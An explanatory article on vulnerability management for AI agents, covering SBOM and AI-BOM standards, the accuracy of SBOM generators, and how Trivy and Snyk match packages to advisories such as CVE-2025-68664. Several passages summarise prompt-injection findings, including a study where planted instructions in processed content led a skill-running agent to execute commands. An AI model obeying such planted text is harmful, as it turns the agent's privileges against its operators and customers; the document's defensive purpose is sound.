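# Vulnerability management, SBOM consistency and model-file scanning for AI agents

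## The parts of an AI agent and the vulnerability management loop

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as querying a database, sending an email or running a script. The company that runs an agent usually writes little of it. Other people supply the packages, the tools and often the model, and any of these can contain a security flaw or deliberately hidden code. Vulnerability management is the practice of finding such problems, deciding what to do about each one, and making sure that the decision took effect on the machines in use. The practice is much older than agents; NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* is the fourth version of a text that the US standards institute first published in 2002. Agents add new kinds of component to manage, some of which arrive while the software is running.

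### A customer-support agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop uses a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and issues small refunds. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment that holds a program together with the files it needs.

The container's bottom layer consists of operating-system packages, such as the encryption library and shell of a Linux distribution. The next layer contains Python packages from PyPI and JavaScript packages from npm, the main public registries for the two languages. One of the Python packages is the agent framework, which sends the conversation to the model, reads the tool call that comes back and executes it. Another is LiteLLM, a gateway that lets the shop switch between model providers without rewriting the agent. It holds the shop's keys to those providers.

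The tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The support agent has two, a Python server that queries the order database and a Node.js server that sends email, and each brings its own packages. The refund procedure is a skill, which is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, and found that 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were plain text. A skill's commands run with the user's privileges, so a careless refund script can do anything the agent's account can do.

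The agent also uses two models. A small classifier sorts incoming emails by urgency. The shop downloaded it as a file from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the agent loads it at start-up. Loading involves deserialization, which rebuilds a program's objects from bytes in a file or a network message. In Python's built-in pickle format, those bytes are instructions that run on loading, so a model file can also be a program. The large language model that writes the replies runs on its provider's servers, and the agent calls it over an API, so the shop has no file to scan. The shop can record the provider, the model's name and the version, but has to trust the provider for the rest.

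### Dependencies, lockfiles and images

A dependency is a third-party component that software needs. The agent framework is a direct dependency, because the shop's developers chose it. The framework needs an HTTP library, which needs a package of certificates. Those two are indirect dependencies, and perhaps nobody at the shop has heard of them. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes one such chain. A code editor started a local MCP server, and the launcher automatically fetched what the server needed, including a malicious LiteLLM release that was only minutes old.

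The fetch went wrong because the server's developers had not pinned the dependency to an exact version. Developers often declare a dependency loosely ("2.0 or later"), and the package manager picks an exact version at installation. A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, often with a checksum, so that the next installation gives the same result. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack did not affect users of its official container image, which installs pinned versions.

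However, pinning also keeps a dependency at the same version after someone finds a vulnerability in it. Li and colleagues found that when a skill was published with an already public vulnerability, the vulnerability had been public for a median of 676 days. A fixed release was available in 98.6% of such cases. Five authors who had copied whole package lists from an operating system's Python installation account for 85.8% of the vulnerable exact Python pins, so the figures on those pins reflect the practices of very few people. Still, anyone who uses a lockfile faces the same trade-off, because it keeps out a bad new release but also retains a bad old one unless it is updated regularly.

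To ship the agent, the shop's build system packs all these files into a container image, a read-only template from which any number of identical containers can start. A registry stores the image, and the production servers download it from there. People usually refer to images by tags such as "latest", but a tag's owner can move it to a different image. A digest is a safer reference because it is a cryptographic hash of the exact bytes of a file or image, so changing even one byte changes the digest. Two servers with the same image digest therefore started from the same files. However, their files may differ after the start, because a launcher can download a package into a running container without changing the image's digest.

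### Why an agent raises the stakes

Every Python package that the support agent imports runs with the agent's permissions. The agent needs access to the mailbox, the order database, the refund system and the model providers' keys, so a hostile package could steal much more from it than from a program that resizes pictures.

Agents also remove a person who might have noticed a problem. A developer who types an install command may spot a misspelt name or odd output from an install script, whereas an agent repairing a broken build picks a package, regenerates the lockfile and continues. The essay *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) finds package-management problems in all ten categories of the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks. Its examples include a poisoned npm release that coding agents installed automatically and that stole SSH keys and API tokens.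 The loss of human review is clear in the scenarios and incidents it describes, but the essay doesn't measure how often an agent does worse than a hurried human.

An agent also builds commands from text that strangers send it. Li and colleagues ran 200 skills that their tools had flagged in a live agent and planted instructions in the outside content it processed. The planted command ran in 48.5% of the skills but reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. Almost always, the agent's own shell executed the command before any of the skill's code had started. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small one from 2024, so neither rate should be applied to current agents. The difference between the rates is more informative, because it shows that an organization could repair every skill and still be exposed through the tool that passes model-written text to a shell.

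### Flawed, malicious and unrecorded components

A component can contain an unintentional flaw, be malicious, or be missing from the organization's records. These problems need different checks.

**Flawed components.** A flawed component contains an honest mistake by its author that someone has found. A CVE ID, such as CVE-2025-3248, publicly identifies one disclosed vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the ID lets different parties share and correlate information about the same flaw. To act on it, a team also needs an advisory, a published record of which component versions are affected and which version fixes the flaw. Several databases may publish advisories for the same flaw. Li and colleagues found that 1,838 advisory records covered 1,474 distinct vulnerabilities. A dependency scanner, such as Trivy or Snyk, lists the components and checks whether their versions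 fall within an advisory's affected range.

A match shows that the flawed version is present, but an attacker may not be able to reach the flaw. Of the skills whose dependencies resolved to exact versions, 49.6% used a version with a known CVE, but Li and colleagues found a path from the agent's input to the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of those affected. A clean scan does not rule out flaws, because no advisory covers the scripts that a skill's author wrote. When the researchers tried to exploit 22 flaws in such scripts in a sandbox, they succeeded with 21.

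**Malicious components** are built or altered to do harm. According to *package security problems for ai agents*, the first malicious MCP server found in the wild was an npm package that impersonated the email service Postmark and secretly copied every message to the attacker. Comparing version numbers helps little at first, because the newest release may be the malicious one and nobody has reported it yet. Malicious releases can also come through the maker's own channel, as in October 2026, when attackers pushed a credential-stealing release through the pipeline of LiteLLM (2026).

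Such a component can be recognised by its behaviour. Li and colleagues labelled a skill as malware only if it showed at least two of eight signals, among them code obfuscated to hide its purpose, data going to an unrelated address, and orders of secrecy in the instruction file. Confirmed cases get public records, as vulnerabilities do. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* shows these records with identifiers that begin with "MAL-" instead of "CVE-". Scanners may not receive both kinds of record. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, the company's advisory database long handled malware on a separate path that covered only npm. The remedy also differs. Upgrading fixes a vulnerability but does not undo the theft of a key, so the shop has to remove the package and replace every credential that the package could have read.

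Signatures can confirm that a skill package is intact, but as the survey *Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out, they cannot show what its natural-language text will lead a model to do.

**Unrecorded components.** A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner bodies, calls it "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". It should give each component's name, version, identifiers, hash and dependency relationships, and should include indirect dependencies. CISA wants the list to be complete enough that, if a component is not on it, the reader can conclude that a newly reported vulnerability in that component does not affect the software.

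That inference is false if even one entry is missing. When the support agent's order-database server restarts, its launcher may download a newer version, while the SBOM from last week's build still lists the old one. The new version may be safe, but if a vulnerability is later found in it, the shop can't tell from its records that it is affected. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to conventional SBOMs, which are static and cannot capture changes in the running environment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of package signing and vulnerability databases, because agents load some of their components at run time. Models belong in the SBOM too, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the G7 countries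 adopted minimum requirements for an AI SBOM in May 2026. The check for unrecorded components compares the SBOM with what is running, so it doesn't need an advisory.

### The loop

NIST describes vulnerability management as a life cycle in which an organisation learns which new vulnerabilities affect its assets, plans a response and executes it. Execution includes preparing the response, implementing it, verifying that it worked and monitoring that it stays in place. For a containerised agent, the cycle has seven steps.

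| Step | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| List components | The image, MCP servers, skills and model files | An SBOM tied to the image's digest |
| Match to advisories | The SBOM and the current advisories | Findings: component, version, CVE, fixed version |
| Decide | The findings, and knowledge of how the agent uses each component | A decision with a reason and an owner |
| Fix | The decision | A changed lockfile, configuration or set of tools |
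| Redeploy | The changed files | A new image, with a new digest, and new containers |
| Check production | The digest and versions that should be running | A confirmation, or a list of differences |
| Update the record | The confirmed state of production | A corrected SBOM and closed findings, for the next round |

If an advisory covers every version of the gateway's HTTP library below 1.6 and the SBOM lists version 1.4, the scanner reports a finding. NIST distinguishes four responses. The team can accept the risk, perhaps because the agent never uses the faulty feature; mitigate it by upgrading the library or restricting the container's network access; transfer part of it, for instance by moving to a hosted gateway whose vendor does the patching; or avoid it by removing the gateway. Upgrading is the obvious choice when it is available, but the vendor may not have released a patch yet or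 may have permanently ended support.

A developer upgrades the library in the lockfile, the tests pass, the build system produces a new image and the shop deploys it. Before closing the ticket, the shop still needs to check production to show that its customers' emails pass through the fixed code. One server may still be running an old container, and the order-database server may have its own copy of the library, still at version 1.4, in an environment that the lockfile never covered. NIST gives more ordinary reasons for confirming that a patch is installed and has taken effect: some patches do nothing until the software restarts, and a backup can restore the unpatched version weeks later.

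Skipping the last step does damage more slowly, as the SBOM becomes less accurate with each release. The upgrade to 1.6 may have brought in two new indirect dependencies. If the old SBOM stays in use, the next round will flag a library version that is no longer installed and miss any advisory for the new dependencies. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every build or release, which captures changes made through the build but not packages that a launcher fetches afterwards.

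Public skill registries give an idea of what happens without such a loop. Li and colleagues note that skill authors publish without the lockfiles, update bots and automatic checks that keep known-vulnerable versions out of more mature ecosystems. Six months after their first scan, they rechecked the 1,279 skills with vulnerable dependencies that were still on ClawHub. Of the advisories whose status they could determine, 88.7% still applied, and authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in 1.7% of cases. Yet 55% of these skills had released a new version in the meantime, mostly with the vulnerable dependency still included.

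## Producing an SBOM for an agent, and how accurate the tools are

Every later step of the loop relies on the SBOM, but in tests published in 2026, different tools produced very different SBOMs from the same code.

### One SBOM entry

The support agent's SBOM might hold the following entry for the gateway's HTTP library. The names are invented and the digest is shortened.

```json
{
  "components": [{
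    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/examplehttp@1.4.0",
    "supplier": {"name": "Example HTTP Project"},
    "name": "examplehttp",
    "version": "1.4.0",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41b"}],
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "MIT"}}],
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/examplehttp@1.4.0"
  }],
  "dependencies": [{
    "ref": "pkg:pypi/examplehttp@1.4.0",
    "dependsOn": ["pkg:pypi/examplecerts@2.1.0"]
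  }]
}
```

The package URL, or purl, combines the ecosystem, name and version in one string, which distinguishes this PyPI package from an npm package of the same name. The hash is the digest of the package file, so the shop can check that it installed the file the entry describes. The licence matters more to the shop's lawyers than to its security team. The relationship in the last block shows that the HTTP library needs a package of certificates, which has its own entry.

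Real entries are often messier. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SBOM with two entries for version 3.7.3 of the package jekyll. Their purls differ by a stray plus sign, and only one entry lists a licence. In the SBOMs from one popular tool, about a fifth of the packages shared a name with another entry.

### SPDX, CycloneDX and the US minimum elements

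The example uses CycloneDX, a format from the software-security foundation OWASP. The other common format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both are formal standards and can hold everything in the example. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organizations tend to prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for vulnerability management and automated builds. The widely used version 2.3 of SPDX lists the main program among its own dependencies, while CycloneDX describes it in a separate metadata section.

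CycloneDX has only two mandatory fields, the format's name and its version, so a file that lists no packages is still valid. SPDX has four, which also describe only the document. All six tools that Wang and colleagues tested filled in every mandatory field, and the researchers warn that this creates an "illusion of completeness".

Governments ask for more. The current US text, which CISA and its partners published on 29 July 2026 to replace a 2021 list, lists 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationships. The other nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, its version and timestamp, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool, and the "generation context", the stage of development at which the SBOM was made.

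Ten of the 17 fields are new, including the hash, the licence and the details of the tool. "Producer" replaces "supplier" because people disagreed on whether a distributor counted as a supplier. In the example, the producer is the project that wrote the HTTP library, even though the shop downloaded it from PyPI. The 2021 text specified only top-level dependencies, while the new one also includes indirect ones at any depth. An author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

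CISA tells organizations to accept any widely used SBOM format, which currently means SPDX or CycloneDX. Since August 2025, the guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI, 2025) has required at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1. CISA's guidance is not legally binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide an SBOM.

The measurements below don't support CISA's claim, made when explaining its changes, that tools have improved so much since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate".

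### Four places to look for components

An SBOM generator is a program that finds components and writes the entries. Trivy is both a scanner and an SBOM generator, and other well-known generators are Syft and cdxgen. The components a generator finds depend largely on where it searches.

| What the generator reads | What it finds in the support agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source manifest | The packages the developers chose, with the version or range they declared | Most indirect dependencies, and often exact versions |
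| Lockfile | The exact version of every direct and indirect Python package | Linux packages, and MCP servers with their own package lists |
| Finished image | Linux packages, and the installed Python and Node.js packages | Code that left no package record, and anything fetched after the start |
| Running process | The libraries and modules loaded so far | Installed code that has not run yet |

Developers declare their direct dependencies in a manifest, such as Python's requirements.txt. If the shop's manifest lists the agent framework as version "2.0 or later", an SBOM generator can't get the exact version from it. Some generators query the package registry and may record the newest release even though the shop installed an older one. Others omit the package from the SBOM.

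Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, tested such choices under controlled conditions. They wrote small packages in six programming languages, built them into test projects in various ways, and checked whether the packages appeared in the SBOMs that five generators produced. They ran 45 tests on each generator, 225 in total, all with default settings. For Python, Syft and Trivy passed the package-manager test that gave an exact version but failed those that gave a version range or no version, because by default they don't infer the version.

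A generator can also run the package manager and record what it would install. This is more accurate, but it may execute code from the project being scanned. The documentation for ORT, another of the five, warns of this risk, and a user's report of the same behaviour in cdxgen led to a CVE. Generators often run on build servers that hold valuable keys, so teams using this method should run it in a container that has no keys.

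A lockfile solves the version problem for the packages it covers. Reichmann and colleagues created lockfiles for their test projects because some of the tools rely on them, and most of the tests with package managers then succeeded. But the lockfile for the support agent's Python code does not cover the Node.js server that sends email or the underlying Linux distribution.

The finished image contains all of these. A generator can read the distribution's package database and the metadata that pip and npm leave beside installed code. The resulting list is longer than the lockfile's, partly because the base image includes packages that nobody on the team chose.

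Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, built a pipeline that lists a program's components by intercepting imports and model loading while it runs. This can catch a plugin that no manifest mentions. But if nobody asks for a refund during the run, the libraries behind the refund tool may never load, and the list will then omit them. The list also describes only a single run on one machine.

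For the shop, the finished image is probably the best place to start, because that is what the servers download. The lockfile is a useful check, and a package that appears in only one of the two is worth investigating.

### Copied code, linked libraries and missing metadata

If a developer copies a function for parsing email headers from an open-source library into the agent's own code, the agent will share any flaw later found in that function, but no manifest, lockfile or package database will mention the library. Reichmann and colleagues copied a source file into a test project in each of the six languages, and none of the five generators found it in any project. According to an industry analysis they cite, 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 were copied and pasted, though most of those lines presumably contain no vulnerability. CISA recommends listing borrowed code as if it were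 the project's own modified copy of the original, with a dependency relationship. Since the generators can't find such code, the developer has to remember to record it.

Statically linked libraries cause similar trouble because static linking copies their machine code into the finished program, leaving no separate library file. In the Java version of this test, cdxgen and Syft found the library because Java archives usually keep metadata about what went into them, but Trivy missed it. No generator found the library in the Rust or C versions.

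Python doesn't compile programs this way, but Python agents still depend on compiled code. Reichmann and colleagues mention Pillow, a common imaging package, parts of which are written in C and can have memory errors that are rare in pure Python. In another test, a program called the system's standard C library directly, and all five generators missed the library. An SBOM may therefore list a Python package but omit a C library inside it. If an advisory names only the C library, the scanner finds no match.

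Sometimes an ordinary package has poor metadata. Wang and colleagues examined 100 Python repositories by hand and found 660 dependencies, 491 of them without an explicit version. Some projects listed their dependencies in install.txt, which generators don't read. A generator that reads the source code instead has to match the import name "cv2" to the package "opencv-python". Registries also have gaps. For example, a PyPI query for elasticsearch may return no licence, although the project's web page states one.

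### How far six generators agree

Wang and colleagues also ran the largest comparison so far. They tested six generators (cdxgen, Syft, ORT, GitHub's gh-sbom, Microsoft's sbom-tool and ScanCode) on 3,287 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each, split roughly evenly among C/C++, Java and Python. They used the October 2024 versions of the tools, then repeated the experiment with the October 2025 versions. The two rounds produced 55,444 SBOMs in total.

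To compare two SBOMs of the same repository, the researchers first paired up the packages. Each possible pair received up to one point each for similarity of name, version and purl. The names had to match exactly, and the total had to reach two points. The consistency for the repository was then

*number of paired packages ÷ number of packages in the longer list*

and the score for two tools was the average over all repositories that both could process. For example, if one tool lists 100 packages and another lists 40, all of which pair up, the consistency is 40%.

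Consistency averaged over all pairs of tools was 7.84% for C/C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that either list is wrong. In the example, the shorter list may be correct but contain only direct dependencies. Some disagreements were about details. For ORT and sbom-tool on C/C++ code, the score rises from 2.7% to 76.2% if only the names have to match, mainly because ORT seldom filled in the purl.

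The method is lenient about version differences. Versions 1.4.0 and 1.6.0 of the HTTP library differ only in the second number, so they receive about 0.83 points for similarity and need very few more points from the purl to count as a pair. But this difference would be the only one that matters for a vulnerability that version 1.6.0 fixes.

Agreement also varied widely between pairs of tools. Syft and cdxgen reached 63.9% on Java, whereas every pair that included ScanCode scored about 3% or less. Without ScanCode, the averages would still be only about 10% to 16%, so it isn't the main reason they are low. A single tool's results could also differ by output format. On C/C++ code, gh-sbom's agreement with Syft was 32.4% when both wrote SPDX and 9.2% when both wrote CycloneDX, because gh-sbom uses different data sources for the two formats.

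A year later the averages were 6.77% for C/C++, 8.42% for Python and 8.70% for Java, which the researchers do not consider a significant change. They also compared each tool with its own earlier version and found an average consistency between 47% and 53%. A team that updates its generator may therefore see about half the SBOM change even though the software is the same. CISA's new fields for the tool's name and version at least let the team recognise the cause.

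### How accurate the lists are

Agreement between tools is only indirect evidence of quality, because two tools can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore used their 660 hand-checked Python dependencies as an answer key. In the table below, precision is the share of the packages a tool listed that are in the key, and recall is the share of the packages in the key that the tool listed. The licence column covers only packages the tool found.

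| Generator | Usable SBOMs (of 100) | Precision | Recall | Correct licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 36 | 73.8% | 58.5% | 8.7% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 29.8% | 43.0% | 14.8% |
| sbom-tool | 100 | 14.5% | 24.4% | 18.5% |
| ORT | 84 | 12.0% | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| Syft | 100 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

ScanCode found none of the packages. The best tool, gh-sbom, missed about four in ten. It produced a usable SBOM for only 36 repositories because it depends on a GitHub feature that many projects switch off.

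Licence accuracy was below 20% for every tool. Licence information often isn't in the repository, so a tool that doesn't look it up online, such as Syft, has little to report. This is a serious problem for a company that relies on SBOMs to check its licence obligations, but it doesn't affect searching for vulnerabilities.

The precision figures are probably too low, because the answer key contains only the dependencies that the researchers could establish from the repository. A tool that correctly identifies further indirect dependencies loses points for them. The key is similarly strict about versions. If the repository gives no version, only a blank counts as correct. The low recall is harder to excuse, because the missed packages were visible in the project's files or code.

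Reichmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that generators detect packages from package managers reliably. The two results are compatible because their test projects had standard file names and freshly made lockfiles, while Wang and colleagues used popular repositories as they were. If the shop keeps a complete lockfile, its results should be closer to those of Reichmann and colleagues. Neither study tested container images, where installed packages have exact versions, so the low recall figures shouldn't be applied to an image scan. Wang and colleagues also didn't test Trivy.

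### What counts as a component

Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of a common definition of a component. Reichmann and colleagues compared five official definitions and found that they conflict. For example, a 2021 US executive order on cybersecurity would count an external API as a component, but the German guideline would not. The generators also differ in what they count. Trivy listed lockfiles as applications, Syft listed a Java build helper, and four of the five generators listed the Rust language itself. Most of the false positives in the tests were entries like these, and plain errors such as wrong version numbers were less common.

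If an SBOM doesn't list the Python installer pip, the software may not include it, or the tool may have left it out on purpose, as cdxgen does. The reader can't tell which, so CISA's idea that a missing entry rules out a vulnerability doesn't work for components that tools may omit on purpose.

Reichmann and colleagues propose defining a component as any part from an outside source that can introduce vulnerabilities because it ships as executable code or runs with the program. This test is sensible for ordinary software, and it covers the support agent's two MCP servers, which run on the shop's own machines, and any scripts in its refund skill. But Reichmann and colleagues deliberately exclude external services, so the SBOM would omit the large language model that writes the replies and any MCP server that another company hosts. A text-only skill is a doubtful case because it contains no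 code but still directs what the agent does.

### What an AI-BOM adds

An AI-BOM extends the SBOM to such parts, and to models and data. The minimum elements from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) are the closest thing to an official list. They are voluntary and add to the ordinary SBOM fields. They fall into seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

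For the shop's email classifier, the model fields would include the name, version, producer, licence and digest. The digest is needed because a publisher can replace a model file without changing its name. The description field covers the model's known limitations and its lineage, meaning the base model it was fine-tuned from. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, the shop needs the lineage to know whether its classifier may have inherited it. For each dataset, the G7 fields include its origin, its digest, how its makers collected and labelled it, and whether it contains personal data.

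The hosted language model also gets an entry, but the shop cannot compute a digest for it. Under the G7 text, authors should mark the value as unknown in such cases.

The G7 text has no field for prompts or skills and doesn't mention MCP servers, although some of its broader fields could hold them. For example, a local MCP server would fit the field for "tools used by the AI system", and a remote one would fit the field for data flow to external services. The working group also considered a field for how much an AI system may decide on its own, since this affects how much damage a compromise could do. It left the field out, partly because countries may address this in other ways.

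Until a standard settles these points, the shop can use the ordinary SBOM fields. An MCP server is a software package, so it can have a purl, a digest and dependencies. Its tool descriptions should have a digest as well, because the model reads them when it chooses a tool. Each file in a skill can have a digest, and the scripts may have dependencies. The system prompt is worth listing as a text file with a version and a digest, because a changed prompt can alter which tools the agent calls even when every package stays the same.

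### SPDX, CycloneDX and TAIBOM

SPDX gained its AI fields with version 3.0 in April 2024. An open working group of 92 participants wrote them after considering 103 candidates. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who took part, report that the group kept 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets, and made only 11 mandatory to encourage adoption. The fields cover training, known biases, limitations, energy use and data collection. The group postponed fields for configuration and deployment because the information was hard to capture. This leaves a gap for agents, whose prompts and tool settings belong in those fields.

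CycloneDX treats a model as another type of component. In *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for an SBOM-checking tool, the model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" and each training set is a component of type "data". The model component includes a model card, a short document in which the publisher describes the model's purpose, training and limits. Radanliev and colleagues added further fields to CycloneDX, including digests of the model, the container and the program's output. They report that their pipeline matched vulnerabilities with 96.2% precision, but they tested it on a cancer-prediction model in a simulated research environment, which has little in common with an agent that calls tools.

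*TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials; Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on proof. It defines separate records for training data, training code, model weights, configuration and the running system. The makers sign the digest of each record and link the record to those it came from. An auditor could follow the signed links from a running classifier back to its weights, then to the training code and data. If somebody swaps the weights after signing, the digest no longer matches. When a CVE appears in a training library, the owner can also use the links to look up which models came from code that used it.

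Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four use cases and rate TAIBOM best in all four. They base the comparison on their own reading of the designs, not on measurements, and it is somewhat unfair to SPDX. They write that SPDX treats datasets as generic files and has no structure for their origin, but SPDX 3.0 has dataset fields for origin. SPDX and CycloneDX can also store digests, and an author can sign the whole SBOM. TAIBOM's actual addition is the chain of signed links between data, code and weights.

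That chain is only as reliable as the people who sign it. If a dataset already contained poisoned examples when its maker signed it, the signature is still valid. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" here does not mean "secure", and that they have yet to work out how to withdraw trust from a component that turns out to be bad. For very large datasets, which are impractical to sign whole, they suggest signing samples. TAIBOM has no specific records for prompts, MCP servers or skills.

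### Which fields the shop can check

None of the three approaches removes the difference between facts that the shop can verify and statements that it has to believe.

| Part of the agent | What software can check | What rests on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| Python package | Name, version, digest | Who wrote it, and whether the stated licence is valid |
| Downloaded classifier | Digest, file format, size | Base model, training data, known limitations |
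| Hosted language model | The model name that the API returns | The weights, the training data, and whether either has changed |
| Dataset | Digest, if the shop has a copy | Origin, consent, method of collection |
| Local MCP server | Version, digest, dependencies, list of tools | What an outside service does with the data it receives |
| Remote MCP server | Address, list of tools | All the code behind it |
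| Skill | Digest of each file, dependencies of its scripts | Its stated purpose |
| The shop's own prompt | Digest | Nothing |

The entries in the middle column are mostly about identity. A matching digest proves that the classifier on the server is the file the shop approved, but it doesn't show what data the publisher trained the classifier on. Identity is more urgent for vulnerability management, because it is enough to determine whether the shop runs a component that somebody has just reported.

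Automation helps only partly with the right-hand column. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a large software company that could automatically fill 40% of the AI-BOM fields for third-party models, using web pages and interfaces such as Hugging Face's. Much of this information originally comes from the publisher, so copying it saves typing but doesn't verify it. Recording the source of each value would help later readers distinguish a digest the shop computed itself from a sentence a program copied off a model card.

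## How Trivy and Snyk find known vulnerabilities in agent dependencies

Trivy is an open-source dependency scanner from Aqua Security. Snyk is a company that sells several scanners, including Snyk Open Source for source projects and Snyk Container for container images. The tools follow much the same procedure, and their results differ mainly because they identify packages differently and use different advisories.

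### From an image to a list of findings

When the shop scans the support agent's image, the scanner first unpacks it. An image is a stack of layers, each recording the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. The scanner combines the layers into the file system that a new container would start with. Snyk looks for packages only in this final result, so it does not find a package that one step installed and a later step removed. It reads the files without starting the container, so no code from the image has to run.

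The scanner then identifies packages the same way an SBOM generator does, and misses the same ones. It can also start from a finished SBOM, but then it cannot find anything the SBOM omits.

Before comparing package names, the scanner converts them to a standard form. PyPI treats langchain_core and LangChain-Core as the same package, so both become langchain-core. The scanner compares versions using the ecosystem's own ordering rules, because sorting them as text would put 1.2.10 before 1.2.5, even though 1.2.10 is the later release. Under those rules, the test release 1.3.0a1 comes before 1.3.0. Linux distributions also add suffixes, such as the "-3" in 2.20.0-3, to number their own revisions of a release.

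Finally, the scanner looks up each package, compares the installed version with the affected ranges, and reports any match with its severity and a fixed version. It usually uses a local copy of the advisories. Trivy downloads and caches its databases automatically, according to its manual page *Vulnerability Scanning*. A scanner with an old copy will miss recent vulnerabilities even if it identifies every package correctly.

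### The matching rule

The lookup and the version test fit in a few lines.

```
for each component (ecosystem, name, version):
    name = normalise(name, ecosystem)
    for each advisory filed under (ecosystem, name):
        for each affected range in the advisory:
            if introduced <= version
               and (no fix exists or version < fixed):
                report component, CVE, severity, fixed version
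```

The range starts at the first affected version and ends just before the fixed version. If no fix exists, the range has no upper limit. The lookup includes the ecosystem because unrelated PyPI and npm packages can share a name.

The comparison itself is simple, and errors usually come from its inputs, which are the component's identifier and the advisory's version ranges.

### langchain-core and CVE-2025-68664

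Suppose the shop built its agent with LangChain, a popular agent framework whose central Python package is langchain-core. In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in how the package saves objects as text and rebuilds them. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key, but the saving functions did not escape ordinary data containing the same key. LangChain could therefore later rebuild an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

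GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the advisory for the flaw, warns that an attacker could extract secrets from environment variables, where many agents keep their API keys. The data that exploits the flaw could arrive in the language model's response after a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions). The advisory lists two affected ranges of langchain-core on PyPI, versions before 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5, because the maintainers fixed both an older and a newer line of releases.

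| Component as the scanner sees it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core 1.2.4, PyPI | 1.0.0 ≤ 1.2.4 < 1.2.5 | Match, correct |
| langchain-core 1.2.5, PyPI | 1.2.5 is not below 1.2.5 | No match, correct |
| langchain-core 1.2.5, identified by its Git repository | Version appears in OSV's list for the repository | Match, wrong |
| langchain-core 1.2.4, mislabelled as the npm package @langchain/core | 1.2.4 is above the npm fix, 1.1.8 | No match, wrong |

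The false alarm in the third row comes from a real record in OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a public database that collects advisories from many sources. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), which a program generated from the official CVE entry, identifies the affected software by LangChain's Git repository instead of by the PyPI package. The repository has held the code of dozens of packages. The record's list of affected versions includes langchain-core 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7, which all contain the fix, along with versions of more than 30 sibling packages such as langchain-anthropic. The list also omits langchain-core 1.0.0, which is vulnerable. A scanner avoids these errors if it looks up the PyPI package in GitHub's advisory instead of relying on this list.

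In the fourth row, the mistake is in the SBOM. LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw, tracked separately as CVE-2025-68665, which GitLab lists as fixed in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8. If a generator labels the shop's Python package as the JavaScript one, the scanner checks 1.2.4 against the wrong ranges and finds nothing. This mistake is worse than the false alarm because it gives no one a reason to investigate.

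Even the correct result for 1.2.5 went out of date. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), which GitHub reviewed in May 2026, covers a later flaw in langchain-core that affects versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.3.3. An unchanged image with version 1.2.5 could therefore pass a scan for LangChain flaws in January and fail in May. The shop needs to rescan the images it already runs as well as the ones it is about to deploy.

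### What Trivy and Snyk read

| | Trivy | Snyk |
|---|---|---|
| Linux packages | Those from the distribution's official vendor | dpkg, rpm and apk packages (the Debian, Red Hat and Alpine families) |
| Application packages | Python, Node.js and other language packages | Those for which it finds a manifest file |
| Software installed without a package manager | In some cases | Popular programs |
| Advisories for Linux packages | The distribution's own | Snyk Vulnerability Database |
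| Advisories for Python packages | GitHub Advisory Database | Snyk Vulnerability Database |
| MCP servers and skills | The ordinary packages they contain | The same, plus a separate tool, Agent Scan |

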